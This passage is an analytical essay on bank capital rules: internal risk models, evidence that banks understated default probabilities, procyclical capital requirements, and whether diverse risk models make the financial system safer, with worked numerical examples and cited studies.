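In January the office exceeded its VaR limit on four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, which appeared to halve its VaR immediately, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank soon discovered that it hadn't implemented the new model properly and went back to the old one. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), as quoted by Common Dreams (2013), says that the office's analysts had concluded that the old model overstated risk, and that the office then "hurriedly adopted" the replacement while in breach of its limit.

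The analysts may have believed what they said about the old model, but nobody seems to have checked as urgently whether the new one understated risk. The immediate pressure came from a trading limit rather than required capital, although VaR was also a component of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

Another JPMorgan model gave a good warning. It estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress. At the end of February, its estimate for the Chief Investment Office was $6.3 billion, more than 300% higher than seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". By December the losses had exceeded $6.2 billion.

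Levin concluded that regulators should promote standardized models and limit banks' discretion. The case supports at least as well the narrower point that the people running the portfolio should not have been able to dismiss one number and replace another. JPMorgan's own research team had built the model that produced the warning.

### Could banks have picked favourable loans?

Banks choose whether to apply for internal models and, as VoxEU pointed out, probably do so only if they expect to gain. The loans under those models might therefore differ from other loans in ways that have nothing to do with shading. Comparing PDs for the same company removes much of this problem in the German data. Banks there also had to switch whole portfolios and, with few exceptions, eventually all of them. A bank could still have first switched the portfolios whose models happened to be too optimistic. But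 then the models should have underestimated the risk of old loans in those portfolios about as much as that of new ones.

American syndicated loans allow a tighter comparison because several banks share and rate the same loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used quarterly reports on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. It compared the probabilities of default (PDs) reported by fifteen banks with the median PD for the same loan in the same quarter. The banks' average deviations ranged from 25% below the median to 69% above it.

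Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs), by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point less in their ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets. Lowering PDs raises a bank's ratio, so arithmetic alone would link lower PDs to higher ratios. The link also held when the researchers compared each bank only with itself over time, so it doesn't come simply from some banks being consistently bolder than others.

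A bank short of capital might join only those syndicates whose borrowers it rates highly. Plosser and Santos therefore looked separately at the banks that lead a syndicate, which can't easily stay out because they have fees and a client relationship at stake. For new loans at these banks, the link between low capital and favourable ratings was stronger. One reason for doubt is that some of the fifteen banks were still in a trial period in which their models did not yet set their capital, so favourable models could benefit them only after the trial ended.

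Both of these lending studies also tried to use the shape of the capital formula, but that evidence proves less than it seems to.

Behn and colleagues found proportionally more underreporting for companies with low probabilities of default (PDs), and reasoned that a small cut in PD saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found a stronger link between underreporting and capital for risky borrowers, and reasoned that a bank has to cut a high PD further to save the same amount. These findings are weak tests of gaming if either pattern would have counted as evidence of it.

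### How much depended on the supervisor?

Differences between supervisors can't explain the German gap, since all those banks worked under the same national rules, but they matter more across countries. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After banks gained approval for internal models, their risk-weighted assets fell on average from 51.5% of total assets to 48.6%. For the average bank, that raised the capital ratio from about 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

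That fall alone doesn't show that banks gamed their models. The Basel Committee had meant internal models to lower requirements slightly, and banks might also have moved into safer loans. When Mariathasan and Merrouche allowed for different types of loan, which cut their sample to 148 observations, the average effect was no longer statistically significant. It persisted among banks with little capital. It was also larger where rules on external audits were weaker and where a supervisor had to oversee many banks with internal models. Lax supervision therefore seems to have allowed banks to understate their risks, rather than being a separate explanation for the fall.

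The study also covered banks that later went bankrupt or needed a rescue, a forced merger or nationalization. Banks without internal models reported rising risk before they failed, as they should have. Banks with internal models reported no such rise, and the weakly capitalized ones among them reported a fall.

Even a diligent supervisor would have struggled to see this bias at the time. Behn and colleagues point out that German supervisors assessed hundreds of models one by one, often with too few defaults to prove that any single model was wrong. The supervisors also didn't have the loans' interest rates. The bias became clear only when researchers pooled all the banks' loans.

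The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began a much closer inspection in 2016. For the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings, about 30% of them serious. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, but it ordered corrections and put limits on many models until the banks had corrected them. It estimated that these limits and the model changes it approved would raise the risk-weighted assets concerned by 12%, or about €275 billion, and lower the banks' core capital ratios by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

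Some of the errors were ordinary. A common one was in calculating the average default rate. The rules require the average of the yearly rates, but several banks had instead divided all defaults by all borrowers. In a made-up example from the ECB, a bank's loan book grows over seven years from 500 borrowers to 2,400, while the yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The required method gives 3.1%, while the banks' method gives 2.7% because the recent years, when default rates were lower, had more borrowers and so count for more.

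The choice of years can matter more. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–2017 but 0.8% over 2013–2017, which leaves out the financial crisis. Under the Basel formula, with the same loan terms as in the previous section, a bank needs about 8.6 of capital for a loan of 100 at the higher PD and 6.8 at the lower. The bank would get the same PD whether it chose the shorter period to save capital or because it thought the older data were irrelevant.

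The €275 billion does not measure how far banks deliberately bent their models. The ECB attributed some of the shortcomings to a lack of guidance or to national differences in how supervisors had read the rules. Its inspectors were also looking mainly for models that required too little capital, so the corrections would have gone mostly upwards even if banks' errors had been equally likely in either direction. The review does show that determined inspection can find and correct many shortcomings, though it took several years to cover a few dozen banks.

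### Fixed weights invite a different game

Replacing internal models with fixed risk weights stops banks from biasing their risk estimates, but it also restores the incentive banks had under the 1988 accord to hold the riskier assets within each risk-weight class.

Suppose a bank can lend 100 to either of two unrated companies and would lose 45% of the loan if the borrower defaulted. The margins below are invented, and the capital figures under the formula come from the previous section.

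| | Safer company | Riskier company |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.38% | 5% |
| Interest above the bank's funding cost | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Expected loss | 0.17 | 2.25 |
| Expected profit | 1.83 | 2.75 |
| Return on capital of 8 (fixed weight of 100%) | 23% | 34% |
| Return on capital under the formula | 37% | 23% |

The bank earns more on its capital from the riskier company under a fixed risk weight, but from the safer one if it reports an honest probability of default. A fixed weight leaves the bank nothing to misreport, but its loans get worse because it has reason to favor riskier companies.

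Fixed weights can also draw many banks into the same assets. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya, who argued that low weights on mortgage-backed securities made them so attractive that they became a danger to the whole system. In *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a GlobalCapital columnist argued for combining a risk-weighted requirement with a simple one based on total assets. The simple requirement alone encourages riskier lending, but it can catch a bank whose assets have implausibly low weights. Getting around both requirements is harder than getting around one because they reward opposite things.

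### What a biased estimate is worth

One argument for letting banks use different models is that many separate estimates should contain more information than one, which is true if their errors are independent. Suppose a borrower's true probability of default is 1% and ten banks each make an honest estimate that is typically off by 0.2 percentage points. The average of the ten will typically be off by only about 0.06 points. If every bank then cuts its estimate by a quarter to save capital, the average will be near 0.75%, and with a hundred banks it would typically be even closer to 0.75%. A regulator who compared each bank with the median would not detect the cut, because the median would have fallen too.

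Some banks understate risk more than others, so their estimates differ. Plosser and Santos's results suggest that part of this difference reflects how badly each bank needs capital rather than the borrower's risk. They also found that PDs from banks with little capital explained less of the variation in loan interest rates than PDs from stronger banks did, so the weaker banks' PDs seem to have left out information the lenders had.

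Comparing banks more openly could make this worse. Plosser and Santos warn that banks expecting to be compared may report what they think other banks will report, instead of what they believe. AI firms that assess their own models could face the same incentives. If the owners of ten models all gain from a low number, the models may disagree and still provide much less information than ten independent estimates.

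## Do risk-sensitive capital rules deepen booms and busts?

Risk-sensitive capital rules seem to deepen busts. Even when banks estimate default probabilities honestly, the estimates usually rise in a recession, and capital requirements rise with them. After the shocks of 2008 and 2020, European banks cut lending more where internal models raised their capital requirements, especially if they had little capital to spare. The same mechanism should work in reverse during booms, though the evidence for that is thinner. Economists call this tendency to amplify booms and busts procyclicality.

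### From a recession to a smaller loan book

In a recession companies sell less and are more likely to default, so banks raise their PD estimates. The Basel formula converts higher PDs into higher risk weights, so a bank needs more capital for loans it has already made. Meanwhile, loan losses reduce the capital it has. It could sell new shares, but that is expensive in a recession, and lending less may be cheaper. If only one bank cuts back, its customers can borrow elsewhere, but if many do, some companies lose their credit and invest less or fail. This worsens the recession and raises PDs again.

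Suppose a bank has capital of 70 and corporate loans of 1,000, half to companies with a PD of 0.38% and half to companies with a PD of 1%. Under the charges worked out earlier for unsecured loans, it needs capital of 4.89 per 100 of loans for the first half and 7.39 per 100 for the second. Then a recession doubles every PD, and loan losses, net of the bank's income, reduce its capital by 5. The last column shows the same recession with the charges unchanged.

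| | Before | Recession, charges rise | Recession, charges fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required for the safer loans | 24.45 | 33.30 | 24.45 |
| Required for the riskier loans | 36.95 | 45.95 | 36.95 |
| Total required | 61.40 | 79.25 | 61.40 |
| Capital the bank has | 70.00 | 65.00 | 65.00 |
| Spare capital | 8.60 | −14.25 | 3.60 |

The losses alone would not have forced the bank to cut lending. The higher charges take up 17.85, more than three times as much as the losses. Without new capital, the bank has to cut its loans by about 180 if it reduces both kinds equally, or by 155 if it reduces only the riskier ones. So it has a reason to start with the riskier companies, which probably have the most trouble finding another lender.

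In a recovery, the loop reverses. A bank with exactly the 79.25 of capital it needs for 1,000 of loans could support about 1,290 of loans once PDs halve.

Banks hold spare capital partly because they know recessions happen. In a 2012 model by the economists Rafael Repullo and Javier Suarez, capital requirements that rise in a downturn can still cause a severe fall in credit. Repullo and Suarez also suggested that risk-sensitive rules may make banks more solvent in the long run, so a deeper credit cycle does not by itself justify rejecting the rules.

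### German loans after Lehman Brothers

Germany introduced internal models gradually, so when Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some companies had a loan under an internal model at one bank and a loan under the standardized approach at another. Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2016) studied these companies in *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*. Studying them is more informative than comparing big banks that use internal models with small banks that don't, because the crisis may have hit the big banks harder for other reasons.

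The company's need for credit was the same in both cases. The researchers also compared the two kinds of loan within a bank, which removed the effect of the bank's general health. They found that capital charges on loans under internal models rose by about 0.5 percentage points, while charges on the others stayed constant. Banks cut the loans under internal models by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than the others.

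An earlier draft, *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2013), gives more detail, though its estimates differ slightly. The central comparison used 27,620 loans to 7,159 companies. The average PD rose from 4.1% to 7.8%, and the average risk weight rose by 6.7 points from 43.7%. That is an increase of about 15%, roughly half the increase in the worked example. (The average PD can nearly double without every company's PD doubling.)

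Several other results in the draft fit the capital explanation. After adjusting for differences such as size and capital, standardized loans fell no more at banks introducing internal models than at other banks. Banks with below-median equity cut their internal-model loans by 2.9% more than better-capitalized ones. Banks also cut large loans more, where a higher risk weight raises the capital requirement most.

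These results compare two groups of loans, and a bank could produce such a difference by moving credit from one group to the other without lending less overall. The company-level results make that less worrying, because companies evidently couldn't just switch to a bank with fixed capital charges. In the draft, total borrowing fell by 5% to 10% more at companies that had borrowed only under internal models than at those that had borrowed only under the standardized approach. The published version also found a stronger effect on companies' total borrowing than on single loans.

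German banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were therefore both too low and sensitive to the recession. A bank can understate risk every year and still have to raise its estimates when conditions worsen.

### What the pandemic can and can't tell us

The pandemic was a useful second test because the shock came from outside the financial system, but it was also a difficult one because governments intervened so heavily. Public loans and guarantees in the euro area came to €379.5 billion by September 2020, or about 35% of new lending commitments to companies from March to August. Finadium's *ESRB report warns on regulatory capital knock-on effects from COVID measures* attributes these figures to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system.

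If total lending held up in 2020, the rules may have been harmless, or public support may have hidden the harm. A public guarantee moves much of the possible loss from the bank to the state, so the bank has less reason to stop lending. Moratoria on insolvency delay failures that would otherwise raise estimated probabilities of default. Euro-area authorities also relaxed capital requirements from 12 March 2020.

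Fiordelisi, Fusi and colleagues (2026), in *Lending in a Crisis under Model-Based Regulation*, tried to avoid this problem by studying only very large loans, mostly of €300 million or more, in the first two quarters after the outbreak. Public guarantees covered less than 2% of credit above €250 million. Among banks that used internal models, they compared those close to their minimum capital with better-capitalized ones, again looking at loans to the same borrower.

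The banks closer to the minimum cut credit more. Before the pandemic, their borrowers had performed no differently from other banks' borrowers, so better screening of weak companies doesn't explain the cuts. An earlier version, *Pandemic lending* (2022), found no consistent such effect among banks under the standardized approach. It also found that large companies that depended more on banks with internal models reduced their investment more.

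Loan commitments, or promises to lend later, did not fall in the same way, so banks changed the form of their credit as well as its amount. The researchers think their estimates are probably too low because lending to large companies is less sensitive to the business cycle. That seems plausible, but small companies were also the main users of guarantees, so the study can't show how the capital rules would have affected them without public help.

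The Basel Committee concluded in 2021 that banks would have faced greater stress during the Covid-19 pandemic without its post-crisis reforms and the extraordinary public support. Its chair at the time, Pablo Hernández de Cos, warned against firm conclusions in *Identifying lessons from the current crisis for the prudential framework*, partly because the pandemic shock was so different from the one that prompted the reforms.

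### From falling prices to forced sales

In trading, a similar loop can run in days, with market prices in place of PDs. Suppose a bank keeps its VaR no higher than its capital of 10. It holds assets of 200 with a VaR of 5%, so it is exactly at the limit. When bad news makes markets more volatile and the VaR rises to 6.25% of assets, the bank can hold only 160, so it sells 40.

If the bank and others like it push prices down by 1% as they sell, it loses 1.6 on its remaining assets, which leaves capital of 8.4. The fall in prices also raises measured volatility, say by enough to put the VaR at 6.5%. The limit now allows assets of 129, so the bank sells another 29, even though there has been no bad news since the first piece.

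Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, call risk of this kind "endogenous" because market participants create it by reacting to one another. In their model, financial institutions don't mind risk at all and only a VaR limit holds them back. With a single risky asset, they hold an amount D:

D = (V ÷ γ) × (μ − r) ÷ σ²

V is their capital, μ − r is the return they expect above the safe interest rate, and σ is the volatility they expect. The term γ measures how cautiously the limit forces them to act, and it rises as the limit tightens. Other investors buy more when the price falls. The volatility that the institutions expect has to match the volatility that their own trading helps to create, which gives:

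σ = σ₀ × x × e^(−x) × Ei(x)

Here σ₀ is the volatility that outside news would cause by itself, Ei is the exponential integral, and x is the size of the other investors relative to the institutions' capital. In the paper's illustration, σ₀ is 40% a year. With capital of 20, the formula gives a volatility of only about 11%, because the institutions have room to absorb shocks. With capital of 4, volatility is about 59%. With no capital, it is back at 40%, because there are no constrained institutions left to raise it.

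So the same institutions calm the market when they have plenty of capital and disturb it when they don't. The calm can also be dangerous, because it lowers measured risk, which lets them borrow and buy more. The model also produces correlations between unrelated assets, because institutions short of capital have to sell both. The model's settings are illustrative, so it shows how such a loop can work but doesn't measure how large it is in real markets.

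Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, found similar behaviour at eight large American banks and securities firms. The firms' value-at-risk (VaR) per dollar of assets was stable from 2001 to early 2007, then rose by more than five pre-crisis standard deviations. VaR relative to equity moved much less because the firms cut their leverage, the ratio of assets to equity. A firm that keeps its VaR at a constant share of equity has to halve its leverage when VaR per dollar of assets doubles.

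This doesn't mean that capital rules caused the sales. In Adrian and Shin's model, creditors impose a VaR limit to keep the borrower's chance of failure constant. If a regulator relaxed its rules in a crisis, banks' lenders might still enforce similar limits. A VaR limit also doesn't always amplify a shock. In Samiri's (2024) model, from *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, the limit usually amplifies the effect of changing default rates on banks' balance sheets but can sometimes soften it.

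### Responding to risk and responding alike

Sensitivity and similarity are different causes of procyclicality. Sensitivity is how much a rule or model reacts when measured risk changes, and similarity is how far firms react in the same way. People often blame procyclicality on banks using the same models, without separating these causes.

Under the 1988 risk weights, every bank needed capital of 8 for a loan of 100 to a company, in a boom or in a recession. Losses could still leave a bank short of capital, but the requirement for an existing loan did not rise when the borrower became riskier. A shared rule that ignores changes in risk does not create that kind of feedback.

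But different models can all react in the same direction. Suppose prices have moved by about 1% a day for years and then move by 3% a day for 25 trading days. Four firms measure volatility in the same simple way, but over different lengths of past data. Each sells enough to keep its VaR constant, and we assume for simplicity that the sales don't affect prices.

| Past data used | Measured daily volatility after the 25 days | Share of assets the firm sells |
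|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 1.10% | 9% |
| 500 days | 1.18% | 15% |
| 250 days | 1.34% | 25% |
| 100 days | 1.73% | 42% |

The models give quite different results, but all four firms sell, on average 23% of their assets. They would have sold 25% if all four had used 250 days, so varying the models in this way hardly changes the total. If all four had used 1,000 days, they would have sold 9%. A shared model that reacts slowly would therefore cause less selling here than four different models, though it would also be slow to reflect an increase in market risk.

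Similarity still matters. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, note that any method that learns from past data, including machine learning, will tend to estimate risk as low in quiet times and high after a crisis. They add that diverse views and objectives dampen shocks, because some people buy while others sell. In the example above, the firms differ in their data but have the same objective and the same kind of limit. A pension fund that bought when prices fell would do more to steady the market than a fifth firm with a 750-day window.

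### What the remedies cost

The usual remedies make capital requirements less sensitive to changes in measured risk. One is to rate borrowers "through the cycle", using a probability of default (PD) that reflects average conditions over good and bad years. A "point-in-time" PD instead estimates the risk of default over the next year under current conditions. German banks used PDs of this kind in 2008. In an example in Banque de France's *Are credit ratings procyclical?* (2023), a point-in-time PD moves between 0.5% in an expansion and 2.5% in a recession, while the through-the-cycle PD stays at 1.5%.

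With the Basel formula and the same loan terms as before, the first method requires capital of about 5.6 per 100 in the expansion and 9.8 in the recession. The second requires about 8.4 throughout, so the bank has more capital than it needs for current risk in good years and less in bad ones. Nobody can tell from its reported risk weights when its borrowers are in trouble.

A through-the-cycle rating also requires more judgment, because the bank has to decide how much of a company's decline is temporary. A bank that wants to hold less capital can call more of the decline temporary. German supervisors tried to discourage low estimates by requiring banks to use the same probability of default (PD) for capital and for loan terms such as interest rates. That safeguard is harder to keep if the PD for capital is a long-run average, because a lender pricing a one-year loan in a recession should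 consider the risk of default in that year.

Some evidence suggests that building bad times into a model in advance helps. Banks that use the advanced internal-model approach estimate a "downturn" loss given default (LGD), which assumes that the default happens in a bad economy. Fiordelisi and colleagues found that during the pandemic, lending fell most at banks whose downturn estimates were not conservative enough. Supervisors could have identified those banks beforehand. The drawback is that banks hold more capital against a loan in good times than current losses would justify.

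The output floor has a similar effect where it binds. In the earlier floor example, Bank A had an internal total of 612 and a floor of 725. If PDs double, the internal total rises to about 832. With the full floor in force, the bank's requirement rises by 15% instead of 36%, because it starts from 725 rather than 612. But like the fixed weights, the floor does this by ignoring differences between safe loans.

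Regulators can instead use a countercyclical buffer, which makes banks hold extra capital when credit is growing too fast and lets them use it when conditions get worse. For the bank in the first table, a buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets would have added 19.2 to its requirement before the recession, for a total of 80.6. If the regulator then released the buffer, the requirement would be 79.25, almost the same as before. A bank that had held its usual 8.6 above the requirement could absorb the loss of 5 and keep all its loans.

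Unlike a flat weight, this preserves the difference in charges between a safe loan and a risky one. But the bank's total requirement no longer falls much when its borrowers come to look safer. It also charges careful and reckless lenders the same percentage.

The best evidence for such buffers comes from Spain, which required banks to set aside extra provisions in good years. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues found in 2017 that this smoothed the supply of credit and supported employment and lending to companies in crisis periods. But a regulator has to build a buffer before it can release one. Spain's system was already in place when the crisis came, whereas euro-area banks had little countercyclical buffer to release when the pandemic began.

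Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel doubted in their draft that a countercyclical buffer would have helped much in Germany in 2008, because the shock came from abroad and regulators could not have foreseen it. Markets may also refuse to accept a lower capital ratio in a recession, even if the regulator allows it. They noted that a simple leverage ratio, which sets capital as a fixed share of total assets, would eliminate the requirement's procyclicality. But banks would then need the same capital for a loan with a 0.05% probability of default as for one with a 5% probability.

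## Is a financial system safer when firms use different risk models?

A financial system is usually safer when firms' risk models make different mistakes, because fewer firms then fail together. But firms with separately built models can still end up holding much the same assets, as a group of hedge funds seems to have discovered in August 2007. Banks can become alike even without modelling mistakes, just by each trying to be safe.

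### How careful banks become alike

A bank that spreads its money over more assets is less likely to fail. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they become more likely to fail together, as Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) argued in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*.

In an invented example, two banks each have 100 to invest and capital of 18, and they can invest in two assets. Over a year, each asset loses between 0% and 20% of its value, with every loss in that range equally likely, and the two losses are independent. A bank with all its money in one asset fails if that asset loses more than 18%, which has a 10% chance of happening. If the banks choose different assets, the chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

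If both banks instead split their money evenly between the two assets, each fails only if the two losses average more than 18%, which has a 2% chance. (The losses must total more than 36 points out of a possible 40. On a 20-by-20 square of possible losses, those outcomes form a corner triangle with two sides of 4 and an area of 8, and 8 ÷ 400 is 2%.) Each bank is now a fifth as likely to fail. But because they hold the same assets, they always fail together, so the chance of losing both has doubled from 1% to 2%.

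They could also each hold both assets, one with a 75/25 split and the other with 25/75. The last column below is based on an assumed cost to society of 1 for a single failure and 10 for a double failure.

| Holdings | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that exactly one fails | Chance that both fail | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 18% | 1% | 0.28 |
| 75/25 and 25/75 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.16 |
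| Both 50/50 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0.20 |

Society does best with the 75/25 split, but neither bank would choose it, because moving to an even split cuts its own chance of failure from 2.7% to 2%. Beale and colleagues suggested that regulators might reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. A regulator who forced the banks to separate completely would do harm, because that is the worst of the three arrangements here.

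The best split depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that full diversification is undesirable when a crisis costs more than the same failures would cost separately, and that the best degree of diversification can be arbitrarily low. In the two-bank case, an even split is best if a double failure costs exactly twice as much as a single one. The best split is 75/25 if it costs 10 times as much, and 90/10 if it costs 82 times as much. Crises are rare, so a regulator would struggle to estimate the real multiple.

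In the earlier example of ten lenders, sharing a model left each lender's risk unchanged. Here the banks become alike because it makes each of them safer, so asking them to be more careful won't solve the problem.

### Insurers with one model or four

The two-bank example is about what firms own. Risk models matter because they influence what firms choose to own. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) tested that link in an artificial market in *A simulation of the insurance industry*.

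The simulated insurers cover property in four regions against catastrophes such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Catastrophes strike at random, and a few are enormous. An insurer consults its risk model before accepting a policy. In the main version, its capital must be at least twice its value-at-risk (VaR) in the region where the model estimates the highest VaR. It also tries to spread its business evenly across the regions. It can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or issue bonds whose holders bear the loss if a catastrophe happens.

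The simulation uses four equally inaccurate risk models. Each underestimates the risk in a different region and overestimates it in the other three. In the first setting, every firm uses the same model, so the whole industry takes on too much business in the same region. In the other settings, the firms split evenly between two, three or four models. The researchers ran each setting 400 times for 4,000 simulated months and discarded the first 1,200 months of each run. The same catastrophes occurred at the same times in every setting, so they could not account for the differences in results.

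The table counts events in which more than 10% of firms went bankrupt.

| Models in use | Main version | Without reinsurance | With half the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

Going from one model to four cut these large events by 63%. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, so diversity mostly broke large events into smaller ones, as it did with the ten lenders. With one model, the worst events bankrupted more than a third of the industry. With four, only a few events exceeded 27%.

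Customers gained too. The average number of insurers rose from about 52 to 68. With a single model, about 50% more property went uninsured, mainly because insurers found it harder to spread their business and so turned more of it away.

Capital reduced large events more than diversity did, though. An industry with four models and half the safety margin had more than twice as many large events as one with a single model and the full margin. Doubling the margin with a single model cut large events by 81%. However, capital is expensive, and the simulation assigned no cost to extra models.

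Firms can also become linked through contracts such as reinsurance. Wagner says his analysis extends to banks that insure one another. In the simulation, reinsurance made large events 17% to 27% more common when firms used two or more models, because a failed reinsurer could not pay the insurers that relied on it. With only one model, reinsurance slightly reduced the number of large events.

Heinrich and colleagues concluded that regulators should encourage a variety of models, but their simulation is close to a best case for that advice. They made the four models equally accurate to isolate the effect of diversity, and they made each one weak in a different region. The benefit would have been smaller if the three additional models had been worse than the first or had shared its weak region. Each model's weak region also stays the same for more than two centuries of simulated time, whereas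 a real supplier would presumably revise its model after a hurricane bankrupted a third of its customers.

### August 2007

Such a clean comparison is rarely possible in real markets. The closest thing to an observed case is the week of 6 August 2007, when several successful hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares suddenly lost a lot of money.

Most of the worst-hit funds were "market-neutral". They buy shares that their models rate as cheap and sell an equal value of borrowed shares rated as expensive, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market should cancel out. The profit on each trade is small, so the funds borrow money to increase it. Suppose a fund with capital of 10 buys shares worth 40 and sells borrowed shares worth 40. If the shares it bought fall by 1% and the shares it sold rise by 1%, the fund loses 0.8, or 8% of its capital, even though the market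 as a whole has not moved.

Something like this happened on 7 and 8 August 2007, according to Khandani and Lo (2007) in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*. Model-driven funds lost heavily while the wider stock market was fairly calm. Most kept losing on 9 August, when the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by nearly 3%. Much of the earlier price movement reversed on 10 August, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the recovery. According to press reports, some of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% that month.

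Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Some of those funds then sold too, which set off the kind of selling loop described in the previous section. Investors had put large sums into these strategies for years, which made them less profitable, and funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns. Few people realized how crowded the strategies had become.

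The two researchers could not see the funds' actual trades, so they simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold the best-performing ones. They found that it too would have lost heavily that week. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) simulated portfolios based on five well-known measures, such as a company's book value relative to its share price, and found signs that funds had been unwinding such portfolios since July. Traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also seem to have pulled back from 8 August, just when the funds needed someone to trade with. Khandani and Lo stress that both papers rest on indirect evidence and that their explanation is tentative.

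If this explanation is right, the funds' overlapping portfolios were enough to cause the losses, even if no model was wrong about any company. No regulator had told the funds to use a common model, and they kept their methods secret, but they had studied similar data with similar techniques and found similar opportunities. A regulator could have detected the crowding by comparing the funds' positions, but not by listing their models, which varied widely.

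The episode is weaker evidence of how much such similarity matters for the whole system, because the damage fell mostly on the funds and their investors. Nobody can know how the week would have gone if the portfolios had been less similar.

### Do standard risk weights make banks herd?

Some investors and bankers argue against the standardized approach by warning that it could make banks too alike. In *Embrace internal model diversity*, Bak and van Drooge (2024) objected to British and American plans to restrict internal models. They wrote that if all banks measure risk in the same way, they will all guard against the same risks and overlook the same ones. Risk.net reported in *Internal model cull to create ‘perverse incentives’* that a JPMorgan regulatory expert thought earlier Basel proposals to restrict internal models could encourage banks to invest in the same assets.

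Both had an interest in the outcome. Bak and van Drooge work for PGGM, a Dutch pension investor that takes on part of the credit risk of banks' loans for a return. They say they rely on the banks' internal models to price these deals. JPMorgan is one of the large banks whose capital requirements such restrictions could raise. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the PGGM article offers no data to support it.

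The JPMorgan version is easier to defend. Suppose the regulator sets the risk weight for a type of loan at half of what it should be. Every bank then has the same reason to buy more of these loans. If banks used internal models instead, some might make the same mistake while others held the right amount of capital.

The PGGM version needs a further step, because a bank that has to use a standard weight for capital can still use its own model to choose borrowers and set interest rates. Bak and van Drooge answer that banks will stop maintaining good models once the models no longer affect their capital. That is plausible for a small bank, for which the models are a large expense, but less so for a big lender that would lose money by misjudging its borrowers.

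Critics have also long complained that risk-sensitive rules encourage herding. In his 2000 essay "Sending the herd off the cliff edge", the economist Avinash Persaud warned that such rules were making the financial system fragile. If many banks see the same asset as safe and need little capital for it, they will crowd into it, whether the low capital requirement comes from a regulator's table or from their own models. Common risk weights can also be wrong for political reasons. Persaud (2013) says political pressure kept the weights for housing loans and eurozone government bonds artificially low.

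The same reasoning applies between countries. Romano (2019), a law professor at Yale, warns against too much faith in globally harmonized bank rules. If the business strategies that common rules encourage fail badly, the damage will spread across the world instead of staying under one regulator. Separate national rules would leave some countries less exposed, but no country would want to tighten its rules alone, which was the problem that led to the 1988 accord.

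### Were internal models ever diverse?

Replacing internal models with standard weights reduces diversity only if the internal models were diverse to begin with. In the Basel Committee's 2013 test, banks' internal models gave capital requirements for the same trading portfolio that differed by a factor of three, but banks whose models give different numbers can still make the same mistakes.

Suppose bank A estimates the probability of default (PD) at 0.5% for property companies, 1% for retailers and 2% for shipping companies. Bank B's estimates are 1%, 2% and 4%. The estimates differ by a factor of two in every sector, which would look like healthy diversity in a benchmarking exercise. But both banks consider property the safest sector, so both may lend heavily to it. If they do, and the true PD for property companies is 5%, both will lose far more than they expected.

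The Committee's tests of credit models found roughly this pattern. Banks agreed more on how borrowers ranked than on how risky they were, and all the banks put their estimates through the same formula. In the German data, the banks' average estimated default probabilities were too low in every year studied, so the errors were in the same direction. Some of the differences between banks also reflected how badly each bank needed capital, and that kind of diversity doesn't protect anyone.

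Trading models probably differed more, since most of the spread in VaR estimates remained when the Committee recalculated them with common settings. The spread among EU banks has since narrowed, perhaps partly because their models have become more similar.

In insurance, the diversity of risk models can shrink even when no rule prescribes a model. Three suppliers, RMS, AIR and EQECAT, have dominated catastrophe modelling. Heinrich and colleagues reproduce surveys by Bermuda's financial regulator of which models insurers and reinsurers there used.

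| Share of firms using | 2011 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier's model | 39% | 47% | 59% |
| Two suppliers' models | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| All three | 21% | 14% | 0% |

By 2017, 41% of the firms relied on RMS alone and another 41% combined it with AIR, so about four in five used RMS. A firm that combines two suppliers' models gets a better estimate if the models' errors differ. But if every firm combined the same two, the industry would again share one set of errors.

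Heinrich and colleagues partly blame Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules, which require insurers to use certified models. Getting a model approved is expensive, so an insurer has a reason to rent one from a supplier that has done it many times. This explanation makes sense, but the Bermuda figures support it only weakly, because Bermuda is outside the EU and much of the move to single suppliers happened before Solvency II took effect in 2016. Ordinary economies of scale may explain most of the shift.

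So the move to standard weights has probably removed less useful diversity than its critics suggest. But it has removed some, and a wrong standard weight affects every bank that holds the asset.

### The Federal Reserve's own model

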